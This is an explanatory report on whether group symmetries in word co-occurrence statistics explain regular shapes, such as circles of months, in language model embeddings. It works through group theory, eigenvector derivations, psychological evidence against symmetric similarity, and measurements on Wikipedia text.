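# Do the concepts of natural language have group symmetries that explain how models represent them?

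## What it means for a set of words to have a group symmetry

Language models represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers called the word's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. No one specifies how the vectors should be arranged, yet those for some sets of words form regular shapes. The vectors for the twelve months, projected onto a suitable plane, lie close to a circle in calendar order. Those for historical years form a curved line with two ends.

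Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, attributed such shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months separate them, wherever in the year they fall. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument from cycles to many other symmetries using group representation theory, which classifies the ways a collection of transformations can act on a space. How much of language the explanation covers depends on how many sets of words have a suitable symmetry. People use "symmetry" loosely, so we first need to define it.

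### Groups, actions and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the seasons repeat in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, so there are four possible moves, which are to stay put or to go forward one, two or three seasons. Going forward three seasons and then two is the same as going forward one, because every four steps return to the starting season. These four moves form the cyclic group Z₄. The twelve shifts of the months form Z₁₂ in the same way.

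A group action on a set of words is a rule that assigns each element of the group a rearrangement of the words. The identity leaves every word in place, and combining two elements has the same effect as doing their rearrangements one after the other. For example, Z₄ can act on the four seasons by moving each one forward through the year, so "forward one" sends winter to spring and autumn to winter.

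The orbit of a word is the set of words that the group can move it to. Under the twelve monthly shifts, January's orbit is all twelve months. An action with a single orbit, like this one, is called transitive. If the group contains only the shifts by 0, 3, 6 and 9 months, the months split into three orbits of four, one of which is January, April, July and October.

The stabiliser of a word is the set of group elements that leave it fixed. For calendar shifts, only the identity fixes any word, and an action with this property for every word is called free. The action on the seasons is no longer free if we add a reflection that swaps spring and autumn but fixes winter and summer. The group then grows to eight elements. The action is still transitive, but winter's stabiliser now contains both the identity and the swap. The size of a word's orbit times the size of its stabiliser always equals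 the size of the group, here 4 × 2 = 8.

When an action is both free and transitive, exactly one group element takes any given word to any other. Choosing a starting word therefore matches the words one to one with the group elements. For the months, the starting word matched with zero can be January, but June would work equally well.

Groups can act on vectors too. A representation assigns an invertible matrix to each element so that the matrix for a combination is the product of the two matrices. The seasons supply an example at once. Write down four numbers, one per season, and let "forward one" push each number on to the next season. Inside the four-dimensional space of such lists, some smaller spaces survive every shift:

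- lists with the same number four times, which a shift leaves alone;
- lists of the form (a, −a, a, −a), in which a shift flips the signs;
- lists of the form (a, b, −a, −b), which a shift turns into (−b, a, b, −a), a list of the same form.

Lists of the form (a, b, −a, −b) make up a plane, and the shift acts on it as a quarter turn. No line inside a plane survives a quarter turn, so the plane has no smaller part that the group preserves. A representation on a space with no smaller non-zero subspace that all the matrices preserve is an irreducible representation, or irrep. The seasons' four dimensions therefore break into two lines and a plane. (With complex numbers the plane would split once more, into two pieces on which the shift multiplies by i and by −i. Embeddings have real coordinates, so here the plane is the natural unit.)

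The twelve-dimensional space for the months likewise splits into a line of constant lists, a line of lists that alternate in sign, and five planes, numbered k = 1 to 5. A shift by one month rotates plane k by 30k degrees. These pieces are the harmonics of the year. Plane 1 contains the waves that rise and fall once in twelve months, plane 2 contains those that do so twice, and so on.

### What an action might preserve

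A group can act on a set of words regardless of what the words mean or how people use them. If any twelve words, even "brick" and "however", are arranged around a clock face, Z₁₂ acts on them freely and transitively by rotation. The months alone have 39,916,800 circular orders, counting the two directions separately, and alphabetical order is one of them. Saying that the months have such an action therefore means only that there are twelve of them. The claim becomes informative only when it includes something that the action leaves unchanged.

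A symmetry of a set of words might preserve their meaning. Moving every season forward by one preserves the relation "comes right after", since spring follows winter and summer follows spring, but it does not preserve "is colder than". A claim about the symmetry of meaning therefore has to specify which relations it covers. Karkada and colleagues start from the intuition that no point on a continuum such as the calendar stands out from the rest unless some other strong feature interferes. They treat this semantic symmetry as a reason to expect a trace of it in text, which they then look for.

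The action might instead preserve text statistics, meaning that any two words x and y appear together, relative to chance, exactly as often as the two words the group moves them to. In this report's terms, that is a statistical symmetry, and it can be checked by counting. The alphabetical ring would have this symmetry only if January and July, which are neighbours in the alphabet, appeared together as often as July and June. For the calendar ring, January and February would have to appear together as often as November and December. This condition is strong because a table of co-occurrences for twelve words has 78 independent entries, counting each word with itself, and the calendar symmetry reduces them to seven, one for each gap from zero to six months.

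Whether a model uses a symmetry in its computation is another question. Suppose someone asks a model which month comes five after November. The model might use the group by rotating November's vector 150 degrees around the circle to April. It might instead convert the month to a number or retrieve a memorised answer, neither of which uses the group. Karkada and colleagues propose studying this separately, with one line of research predicting how geometry arises from training and another working out how the parts of a model use it.

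A symmetry at one of these levels does not guarantee a symmetry at the next. May is a month like any other in the calendar, but the string "may" is also a verb, which skews its counts. Karkada and colleagues left the word out when they fitted the axes for their word embeddings, while Storan and colleagues separated the month from the verb before counting. Even if the embeddings form a circle, later layers may not use it.

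*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses the term "group action" for a different question, namely which changes of coordinates turn a representation into one that counts as the same.

### From counts to vectors

Statistical symmetry matters because, in simple models, the counts fix the vectors. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting word x in a corpus and P(x, y) the probability of meeting x and y within the same short window of text. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has the entries

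M*(x, y) = 2 · (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)) / (P(x, y) + P(x)P(y)).

If the two words occurred independently, P(x, y) would equal P(x)P(y) and the entry would be 0. A pair that appears together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance gets 0.4, and a pair that appears together three times as often gets 1. Entries lie between −2, for words that never appear together, and 2. When the ratio of P(x, y) to P(x)P(y) is near 1, the entry is close to the logarithm of that ratio, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

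The models are word2vec-like. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector, then gradually aligns the vectors of words that often appear together and pushes unrelated ones apart. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced the method's loss function with its fourth-order approximation and chose a convenient weighting of word pairs. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose inner products match the entries of M* with the least total squared error.

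That problem has a classical solution. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scale factor. The best d-dimensional embedding uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Coordinate i of word x is √λᵢ times the entry of eigenvector i at x. Karkada and colleagues also solved for how the embedding changes during training. Starting from small random values, the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, largest eigenvalue first, so it learns those with small eigenvalues late or never.

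The approximation is close. Trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, ordinary word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies. Vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed directly from M*, with no training, completed 66.3%. The same method applied to pointwise mutual information, the target that earlier theory had identified, completed only 8.4%. M* therefore accounts for nearly all of this family of models' performance on analogies. For large language models, the theorem supplies only a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

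If the embedding of the full vocabulary has enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the inner products among the twelve months reproduce the twelve-by-twelve block of M* for those months, and that block alone determines their arrangement. Real text violates the eigenvalue condition. Karkada and colleagues found about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones in Wikipedia. In that case, a word2vec model with separate word and context vectors ranks patterns by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. The symmetry argument still holds if the positive and negative parts of M* each have the symmetry, and they propose this as a more realistic assumption in their 2026 paper.

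Storan and colleagues compute all their word embeddings directly from the small table, keeping the positive eigenvalues, without training a model. When those embeddings match the predicted shapes, the match is evidence that the counts are symmetric, but not that trained models follow the counts. The evidence for that second claim is the 2025 result and separate comparisons with activations inside trained networks.

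### Why symmetric counts produce irreducible representations

Suppose a finite group G acts freely and transitively on n words, and M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y) for every element g and every pair of words x and y. Storan and colleagues prove that the coordinates of the embeddings are then entries of the matrices of G's irreducible representations (irreps), up to a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement. For an irrep ρ of dimension d, the word that corresponds to g has coordinates √(λd/n) · ρ(g)ₐₛ, where a and s index the row and column, and λ is that column's eigenvalue. The embedding includes columns in order of decreasing λ.

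The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let S be the matrix that moves the entries of a list along with the words when g acts. Invariance of the counts means that S and M* commute: shifting a pattern and then applying M* gives the same result as applying M* and then shifting. Suppose v is an eigenvector, so that M*v = λv. Then

M*(Sv) = S(M*v) = λ(Sv),

and the shifted pattern is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. All the patterns that share an eigenvalue therefore form a space that the group preserves, and such a space is built out of complete irreps. An irrep of dimension two brings its eigenvalue in at least twice. If a wave that peaks in January is one of the leading patterns for the months, then the same wave with its peak in February must tie with it, and the two together span a plane.

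By Schur's lemma, a linear map from one irrep to another that commutes with the group is either zero or invertible, so M* cannot mix irreps of different types. In coordinates adapted to the irreps, M* is block diagonal, with one block for each type of irrep. If an irrep has dimension d, its block splits into d identical smaller blocks. *Fastest mixing Markov chain on graphs with symmetries* (2007) gives this general form and uses the same fact for random walks.

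When the action is free and transitive, every entry of M* depends only on the group element that carries one word to the other. Storan and colleagues write this as M*(g, h) = C(g⁻¹h), where the kernel C gives co-occurrence as a function of the step between the two words. The smaller block for ρ is then the sum of C(g)ρ(g) over the group. For a cyclic group in complex coordinates, each ρ(g) is a single number, so the block is too, and the sum is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform of the kernel.

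The commuting argument needs only invariance, but invariance alone may not fix the whole arrangement. Suppose that only shifts by multiples of three months preserved the counts, so that the year had three orbits. The leading plane might then show three squares, one per orbit, but the symmetry would not determine their relative sizes and angles. A free and transitive action has only one orbit, so this ambiguity does not arise. If the action is transitive but not free, as with rotations acting on the points of a sphere, a related theorem uses spherical harmonics (the counterpart on a sphere of waves around a circle) instead of the matrix entries.

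Symmetric counts guarantee the shape, but a plot of a neat ring does not establish the symmetry, because the dimensions beyond the first two can still be irregular. Establishing the symmetry requires examining M* itself.

### Four seasons on a ring

To illustrate the theorem with invented numbers, suppose the kernel for the seasons is 1 at step 0, 0.4 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 2. Neighbouring seasons then appear together at 1.5 times the chance rate, and opposite seasons at about 1.1 times.

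| M* | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, because the table is invariant under Z₄. The eigenvectors are the patterns that span the two lines and the plane, and multiplying a row by each pattern gives the eigenvalues.

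| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue but gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect their arrangement. Analysts usually subtract the average vector from all four embeddings before looking for shapes, which removes this pattern and leaves the others unchanged. The largest remaining eigenvalue is 0.9, which occurs twice. Its two patterns, scaled to unit length and multiplied by √0.9, place the seasons in order at the corners of a square: winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67).

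A third dimension, from the eigenvalue 0.3, raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, so the square bends into a saddle. With all three coordinates, the inner product of winter and spring is −0.075, which is the original 0.4 minus the 0.475 contributed by the constant pattern.

The group determines the shape of each piece but not their order, which depends on the text. If the kernel values were swapped, so that neighbours got 0.1 and opposites 0.4, the same patterns would still be eigenvectors, but the alternating one would have eigenvalue 1.2 and the square 0.6. A one-dimensional embedding would then put winter and summer on one point and spring and autumn on another.

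Raising only the winter–summer entry of the first kernel from 0.1 to 0.3 breaks the symmetry. The tied eigenvalues separate into 0.9 and 0.7, and the square becomes a rhombus whose winter–summer diagonal is shorter than the other. Real corpora have at best near-ties of this kind, even for the months. The symmetry explanation becomes weaker as the eigenvalues become more unequal, with no sharp point at which it fails.

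### Networks that learn from symmetric data

Interest in these representations grew out of a different kind of experiment, in which researchers trained small networks on modular addition (addition on a clock face) and found waves of fixed frequency inside them. Those waves are the irreps of the cyclic group. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for two-layer networks that learn to combine the elements of an arbitrary finite group. Under an idealised form of gradient training from a random start, each neuron settles with probability one on a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate where the two differ.

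*Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem of representation theory that the algorithm computes the right product from the empirical finding that trained networks implement it. The irreps a network uses also vary with the random seed. For commutative groups, He and colleagues prove that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the non-trivial irreps. In word embeddings, by contrast, the eigenvalues of M* rank the irreps, and changing the seed does not change their order.

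The larger difference is that He and colleagues train on data from the complete table of products, which lists every pair of elements with its correct answer. In clock addition, raising both a and c by one in any line a + b = c gives another line of the same table. The experimenter has therefore built the symmetry into the data, exactly and for every element, before training starts.

Nobody arranges a corpus this way. People write about Christmas and tax deadlines, and any symmetry in the counts is a by-product of what they chose to mention. Storan and colleagues draw the same contrast and concede that many families of words will lack the required invariance. They picked months, musical chords and celestial objects because the statistics of those sets are demonstrably invariant, at least approximately. Their successes are therefore evidence about whether the theorem applies where its premise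 roughly holds, not about how often a set of words chosen for other reasons would meet that premise.

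## Why most word meanings seem to offer no symmetry

The months, chords and stars that Storan and colleagues picked are a favourable sample for finding symmetry. Words like "furniture", "erosion" and "thumb" are more typical of a dictionary, and there is no obvious way to rotate or reflect them. The arguments that no such way exists are based on the relations between words, experiments about similarity, the mathematics of networks, and how unevenly people use words. Some are weaker than they first appear.

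### Relations that run one way

Every element of a group needs an inverse, but many relations between word meanings have none. For example, a function that replaces each word with the next more general one maps both "poodle" and "beagle" to "dog", so no function can recover the original word from "dog" alone. The same problem arises with "is a part of", which maps both "thumb" and "palm" to "hand", and often with causation, since lightning and a cigarette can both start a fire.

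Mathematicians have other structures for such cases, including semigroups and categories. A semigroup has an associative rule for combining elements, but the elements don't need inverses. In a category, two steps combine only when one ends where the next begins, so "a poodle is a dog" combines with "a dog is an animal" but not with "an oak is a tree". The theorem about embeddings assumes a group, so it doesn't cover semigroups or categories in general.

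This argument rules out less than it seems to, because a symmetry group only has to preserve a relation, and the relation need not be one of the group's operations. For example, "comes right after" runs in one direction, yet moving every season along the cycle by the same number of places preserves it. To look for a symmetry, we therefore have to check whether any rearrangement of the words leaves the relation intact.

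No symmetry of a finite hierarchy can move a word to one of its own superordinates or subordinates. Suppose a rearrangement preserves "is a kind of" and moves "poodle" to "dog". Repeating it must move "dog" to something more general still, and so on upwards. But repeating any rearrangement of a finite set eventually returns every word to its starting place, so "poodle" would have to be more general than itself. The same proof applies to parts and wholes, and to chains of causes that contain no loops. It fails for the infinite set of whole numbers, where adding one to everything preserves "less than". A symmetry can still exchange words at the same level, such as "poodle" and "beagle", and a hierarchy can have many symmetries of this kind.

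### Similarity with a direction

Words might still form a symmetric arrangement if similarity between them behaved like distance, which would require a to be as similar to b as b is to a. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) tested this by asking Israeli students which of two phrasings they preferred for each of 21 pairs of countries, where one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. For all 21 pairs, most students preferred the phrasing with the less prominent country as the subject.

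Two other groups of 77 rated on a 20-point scale how similar the first country in each pair was to the second. The two groups saw the same pairs in opposite orders. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92, p < 0.01).

A perceptual task gave the same pattern. Thirty-two people saw two block letters in quick succession, one a standard they knew in advance, and judged whether the two were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

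Tversky explained these results with a model in which people compare lists of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how salient a set of features is, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one item has lower it. Because people focus on the subject of a comparison, its distinctive features count for more, so α is greater than β. Subtracting the reverse comparison gives

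S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)·(f(B − A) − f(A − B)),

which is positive when b has the more salient distinctive features.

Co-occurrence counts can't show this kind of asymmetry. A pair of words within the same window counts once regardless of order, so M*(x, y) equals M*(y, x). Symmetry under swapping the words in a pair is also different from symmetry under a group action, and a set of words can have either without the other. The experiments therefore don't directly refute statistical symmetry.

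Asymmetric similarity judgments are evidence that the items are unequal. If a symmetry that preserved salience could map North Korea to China, their features would be equally salient and the asymmetry would vanish. In another of Tversky's studies, 40 people listed the features of twelve vehicles. The totals ran from 71 for an airplane to 21 for a sled, so no symmetry that preserves the number of features can exchange those two.

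The results show that directional similarity exists, but not how common it is, because the experimenters chose countries that differed in prominence. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. He also noted a common view that spatial descriptions suit colours and tones better than faces, countries or personalities.

### Better and worse examples

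In experiments that Tversky summarises, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some items as reference points even in the domains that look most regular. She used colours, line orientations and numbers. People preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". When they placed one item on a board to show how far it felt from another, they put 103 closer to a fixed 100 than 100 to a fixed 103, and they put impure colours closer to a fixed pure colour than the reverse. Adding three to every number takes 100 to 103, so this shift would be a symmetry only if people treated the two numbers alike.

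Categories of objects have a similar gradient. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch had people rate how good various items were as examples of their category, across ten categories of common objects. To explain such ratings, Rosch and Mervis ran six experiments in *Family Resemblances* (1975), testing whether the best examples share the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories. In the experiments where people listed the items' attributes, the ratings correlated strongly and positively with how much an item's attributes overlapped with those of other members of its category.

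If text follows the same gradient, that limits the possible symmetries of M*. Under a transitive action, every row of M* contains the same numbers in a different order, so every row has the same total. A robin, which is a typical bird, would then have to be as strongly associated with the other birds, on average, as a penguin is. Rosch and Mervis measured the attributes people listed, not word counts, so their results make unequal totals likely but don't establish them.

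It can also be unclear which words the group should act on. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but on intermediate items such as bookends they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. A symmetry of "the furniture words" can't be tested until someone decides which words those are, a problem that doesn't arise with the months.

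### How rare symmetric structures are

Suppose we ignore meaning and draw a random network whose points (vertices) are words, tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. A symmetry of the network is a rearrangement of the points that takes linked pairs to linked pairs and unlinked pairs to unlinked pairs. Erdős and Rényi (1963) proved in *Asymmetric Graphs* that as the number of points grows, the probability that such a network has any symmetry except the identity tends to zero.

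The simplest case is a swap of two points, which is a symmetry only if each of the other n − 2 points has links to both or to neither. Each does so with probability one half, so a given swap is a symmetry with probability 2^−(n−2). There are n(n − 1)/2 possible swaps, so the expected number that are symmetries is about 0.06 for 12 points and 0.0007 for 20. Rearrangements that move more points are more numerous, but they also require more coincidences. The full proof adds up the probabilities for all rearrangements and shows that the total still approaches zero as n grows.

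Most large networks are also far from symmetric. Erdős and Rényi defined a network's asymmetry as the fewest links one must add or remove to create a symmetry. In a network of n points, this number is at most about n/2, because changing about that many links is always enough to make some pair of points interchangeable. For most large networks, it is close to this maximum.

The result applies only to finite networks, since a random network with infinitely many points is symmetric with probability 1. Every network of two to five points also has some symmetry. In a table of measured associations, however, a symmetry requires equal numbers, not just matching links, so even four words with randomly chosen associations will almost surely have no exact symmetry.

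The theorem describes what to expect without any organising process, but language isn't random. Real networks are much more symmetric than random ones. In *On Automorphism Groups of Networks*, MacArthur, Sánchez-García and Anderson (2007) found symmetries in all eight of the biological and technological networks they examined. The US power grid, with 4,941 points, had about 5 × 10^152 symmetries.

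The number of symmetries is huge because small, independent swaps multiply. If a hundred pairs of points are each interchangeable, there are 2^100 combinations of swaps. MacArthur and colleagues split each network's group into independent factors, and in every network at least 97% of these were "basic", meaning roughly that the factor permutes a few matching points, or matching branches, in every possible way. They expected growth to produce much of this symmetry, because when a network gains points one at a time, many end up as identical twigs on the same branch.

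*Dimension-reduction of dynamics on real-world networks with symmetry* (Ward, 2021) surveyed 1,524 networks of at most a hundred points, mostly chemical structures and animal social groups. Some symmetry was present in 1,227 of them, and in 1,151 of those (94%) it came entirely from a few simple patterns. About 93% of the 1,151 contained the two simplest patterns: end points attached to the same neighbour, and clusters whose members all link to one another. Only a few networks contained a ring of four points with the eight symmetries of a square. The seasons of the calendar would have the same symmetries if reflections counted.

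*Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (Sánchez García, 2018) includes WordNet among its networks. WordNet is a hand-built database that links English words and meanings by relations such as "is a kind of". Of the 145,145 points in its largest connected part, 60.0% can be moved by at least one symmetry, and the other 40% stay fixed under every symmetry. The symmetry arises in 28,456 small clusters, 92.0% of which are basic.

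A lexicon can therefore have a very large symmetry group that gives little information about how its words are arranged. If n words are fully interchangeable, M* has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. All the patterns except the constant one then share a single eigenvalue, and the embedding puts the words at equal distances from one another. The words have no order, and they form a circle only if n is 3.

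Even these swaps may not be symmetries of the word associations in text. WordNet records only whether a link exists, whereas M* records how strong each association is. For example, two dog breeds can occupy equivalent places in WordNet even though writers mention one of them mostly in connection with police work. Sánchez García warns that exact symmetry may be unrealistic in networks whose link strengths come from observation.

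### Unequal words

Two words can be related by a symmetry even if one is hundreds of times more common than the other, because M* removes differences in frequency. M* equals 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), where R(x, y) is the ratio of P(x, y) to P(x)P(y). If writers began to mention February twice as often, in the same mix of contexts, P(February) and the probability of finding February near April would both double, so R would stay the same.

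The same arithmetic accounts for some directional effects. Tversky notes that "leopard" brings "tiger" to mind more often than the other way around, which psychologists have commonly attributed to "tiger" being the more common word. If tigers come up more often than leopards in text, the share of leopard mentions with a tiger nearby will be larger than the share of tiger mentions with a leopard nearby, even though M* has a single value for the pair.

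Frequency still affects how well we can measure that value. In a corpus of 17 million words, a word that makes up one in 100,000 appears about 170 times. By chance, two such words would fall within sixteen words of each other about 0.05 times. If they never do, their entry in M* is −2, the lowest possible value, but a single co-occurrence raises it to about 1.8, close to the highest. So a table of rare words can look irregular even when the underlying statistics are symmetric.

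Extra senses do more lasting damage. Suppose a fraction p of a word's uses have the sense that belongs to the set, and the remaining uses appear near the other words only at the chance rate. The observed ratio is then

R′ = 1 + p(R − 1).

When p is one half, a true ratio of 3 falls to 2, and the entry falls from 1 to 0.67. The whole row for that word shrinks towards zero while the rows for unambiguous words do not, which breaks the symmetry. More text won't restore the symmetry, but separating the senses before counting will, as with the month and the verb "may". Storan and colleagues found that, in general text, the other meanings of star and constellation names dominate the counts.

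Special associations are harder to remove, because they belong to the sense we want. "Salt" and "pepper" appear together in a fixed phrase. For the spices to have a transitive symmetry, every other spice would need a partner as close as pepper is to salt, but cumin has no such partner. Cultural importance breaks a symmetry in the same way only if it changes which members of the set appear together. Christmas makes "December" more common and ties it to words like "gifts", but neither effect alone changes the table for the twelve months.

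Extra senses and fixed phrases, both common in ordinary vocabulary, are therefore obstacles to symmetry, but frequency alone is not. Storan and colleagues concede that many word families will lack invariance, and add that for most of language such structure "might not be immediately clear".

### What an exception has to show

A convincing exception needs a group action that moves at least some of the words, and a reason for choosing that action that doesn't come from the counts. For the months, that reason comes from the calendar. Without such a reason, an analyst could try every way of arranging twelve words in a ring and report the best one, which would look fairly regular even if the counts were random.

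The action must then predict the counts. Storan and colleagues measure how well it does by replacing each entry of M* with the average of all entries the group can move it to, then calculating R², the share of the variation in the original table that the averaged table reproduces.

A high R² isn't enough, because weak symmetries get one automatically. The identity, which changes nothing, always scores 1. An action that swaps just two of twelve words leaves 67 of the table's 78 values free, so it fits almost any table. The test is to shuffle the words at random, apply the same averaging and see how often the shuffled version scores as high. The identity fails because it scores 1 after every shuffle too. Storan and colleagues tried 2,000 random relabellings of their musical chords, and none scored close to the real labelling.

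Passing this test shows that the proposed arrangement carries information about the counts, though a different arrangement might fit better. If the counts followed a line from January to December, a ring in calendar order would still fit them better than most shuffled rings, because eleven of its twelve neighbouring pairs are also neighbours on the line. The two predictions differ most for the twelfth pair, December and January.

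## Months and weekdays: how symmetric the text is

Months are a fair test of the theory because the calendar gives a reason to arrange them in a ring that doesn't depend on word counts. Interest in them began with research on models, when Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched inside language models for features that need more than one dimension. The clearest ones they found, reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, were circles of calendar words.

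### Circles in three models

The search covered OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and the larger Mistral 7B. As a model reads a word, each layer computes a new vector for that word, called an activation. Each activation mixes many features. To separate them, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B.

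A single dictionary vector can describe only a line. Two vectors could cover a plane, but the autoencoder would then need both almost every time, and its training penalises using many vectors at once. It therefore tends to learn a family of similar vectors that point in different directions within the plane. Engels and colleagues looked for such families by grouping the dictionary vectors according to the angles between them. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

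In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Years don't repeat, so a cycle can't explain their circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, which are the directions of second and third greatest variation. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Llama 3 8B also had circles for days and months when it read questions such as which month comes four after January.

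Because people can see circles where there are none, Engels and colleagues also scored every group of dictionary vectors automatically. One score measured whether rotating the plane could make its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The other measured how many points fit in a narrow band, as they would if the plane held separate features that never occur together, such as dog breeds. A circle fits neither pattern well. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the combined score ranked the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

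They found few other interpretable shapes and were unsure why. The method might be too weak, the other features might need more than two dimensions, or there might not be many to find. The last possibility is consistent with few concepts having a suitable symmetry, but this experiment can't distinguish it from the other two.

### When only the interval matters

If M* depends only on the interval between two months, as Karkada and colleagues assume, the circle has a short derivation. The months are numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, and C(s) is the entry for two months s apart. As with the seasons, each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, which makes the table circulant.

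To find its eigenvectors, take a wave that completes k cycles in a year, so that month m gets the value cos(30km°), and multiply it by M*. Entry m of the result is

Σ C(s) cos(30k(m + s)°) = cos(30km°) · Σ C(s) cos(30ks°) − sin(30km°) · Σ C(s) sin(30ks°),

where s runs from 0 to 11. The last sum is zero, because a step of s forwards and a step of s backwards have the same C and opposite sines. All that remains is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on m, so the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

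λₖ = C(0) + 2·[C(1) cos(30k°) + C(2) cos(60k°) + … + C(5) cos(150k°)] + C(6) cos(180k°).

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. For k from 1 to 5, the two waves together give month m the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) · (cos(30km°), sin(30km°)),

which lie on a circle of radius √(λₖ/6). In the second plane (k = 2) the months go round twice, so January and July land on the same point. A plot of the first three components combines the first circle with one wave from the second and produces a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle after the crisp.

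The sizes of the circles depend on C. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia the association between months falls off roughly exponentially, so that each extra month of separation multiplies it by some constant q between 0 and 1. They also allow for wrapping. A passage that mentions April and January may mean the January three months earlier or the one nine months later, so they add up the contributions of all the Januaries, before and after. The eigenvalues are then proportional to

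(1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30k°) + q²).

The denominator grows with k, so slower waves always have larger circles. For example, suppose the association falls by 40% with each month, so q = 0.6.

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue relative to k = 1 | Radius relative to k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

For a calendar divided much more finely than twelve months, the formula approaches

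λₖ = 2σ / (1 + π²σ²k²),

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls to about 37% of its starting value. At high k the radius is then nearly proportional to 1/k. This is why a flat plot of the months shows a plain circle although the faster waves are present too.

### No forwards or backwards

The derivation used the fact that C(s) and C(−s) are equal. They are equal because M* ignores word order, not because of anything particular to months. Karkada and colleagues count the words up to sixteen places on either side of each month, giving nearer words more weight, and Storan and colleagues do the same. If the table also depends only on the interval, it must stay the same when the calendar is reflected, for example by keeping January and July fixed and swapping February with December, March with November, and so on.

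If the table has the twelve shifts as symmetries, it therefore also has twelve reflections, which makes at least 24 symmetries. The meanings of the words don't have the reflections, because reversing the calendar doesn't preserve "comes right after".

This affects how much credit the theory should get. A table that recorded word order would have 144 independent entries, and the twelve shifts would reduce them to twelve. Ignoring order reduces the 144 entries to 78 for any text, so only the further reduction from 78 to seven is a claim about how people write.

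M* contains no information about which way time runs around the circle. If a model represents April as following March, it must have learned that order from something M* leaves out, such as word order.

### Months in Wikipedia

Storan and colleagues tested the claim on text8, a standard 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in which each month appears about 3,000 times. The first measurement below is the R² for averaging M* over each of the seven intervals. The others compare the leading eigenvectors, and the embeddings built from them, with the waves the theory predicts.

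| Measurement | Exact symmetry | text8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² of the interval averages | 1 | 0.87 |
| First pair of eigenvalues | equal | 2.17 and 1.59 |
| Second pair of eigenvalues | equal | 0.88 and 0.76 |
| Share of first pair of eigenvectors in plane 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.86 |
| Share of second pair of eigenvectors in plane 2 | 1 | 0.92 and 0.88 |
| Median step per month in plane 1 | 30° | 31° |
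| Median step per month in plane 2 | 60° | 66° |
| Average cosine between predicted and actual months | 1 | 0.96 |

The cosines compare each month's predicted and actual positions in the first four dimensions, after the best rotation or reflection of each plane. This fitting would raise the cosine somewhat for any prediction, so Storan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the month names shuffled. Over 500 shuffles, the average cosine was 0.35 and 95% of shuffles gave a value below 0.53, which shows that calendar order matters to the counts.

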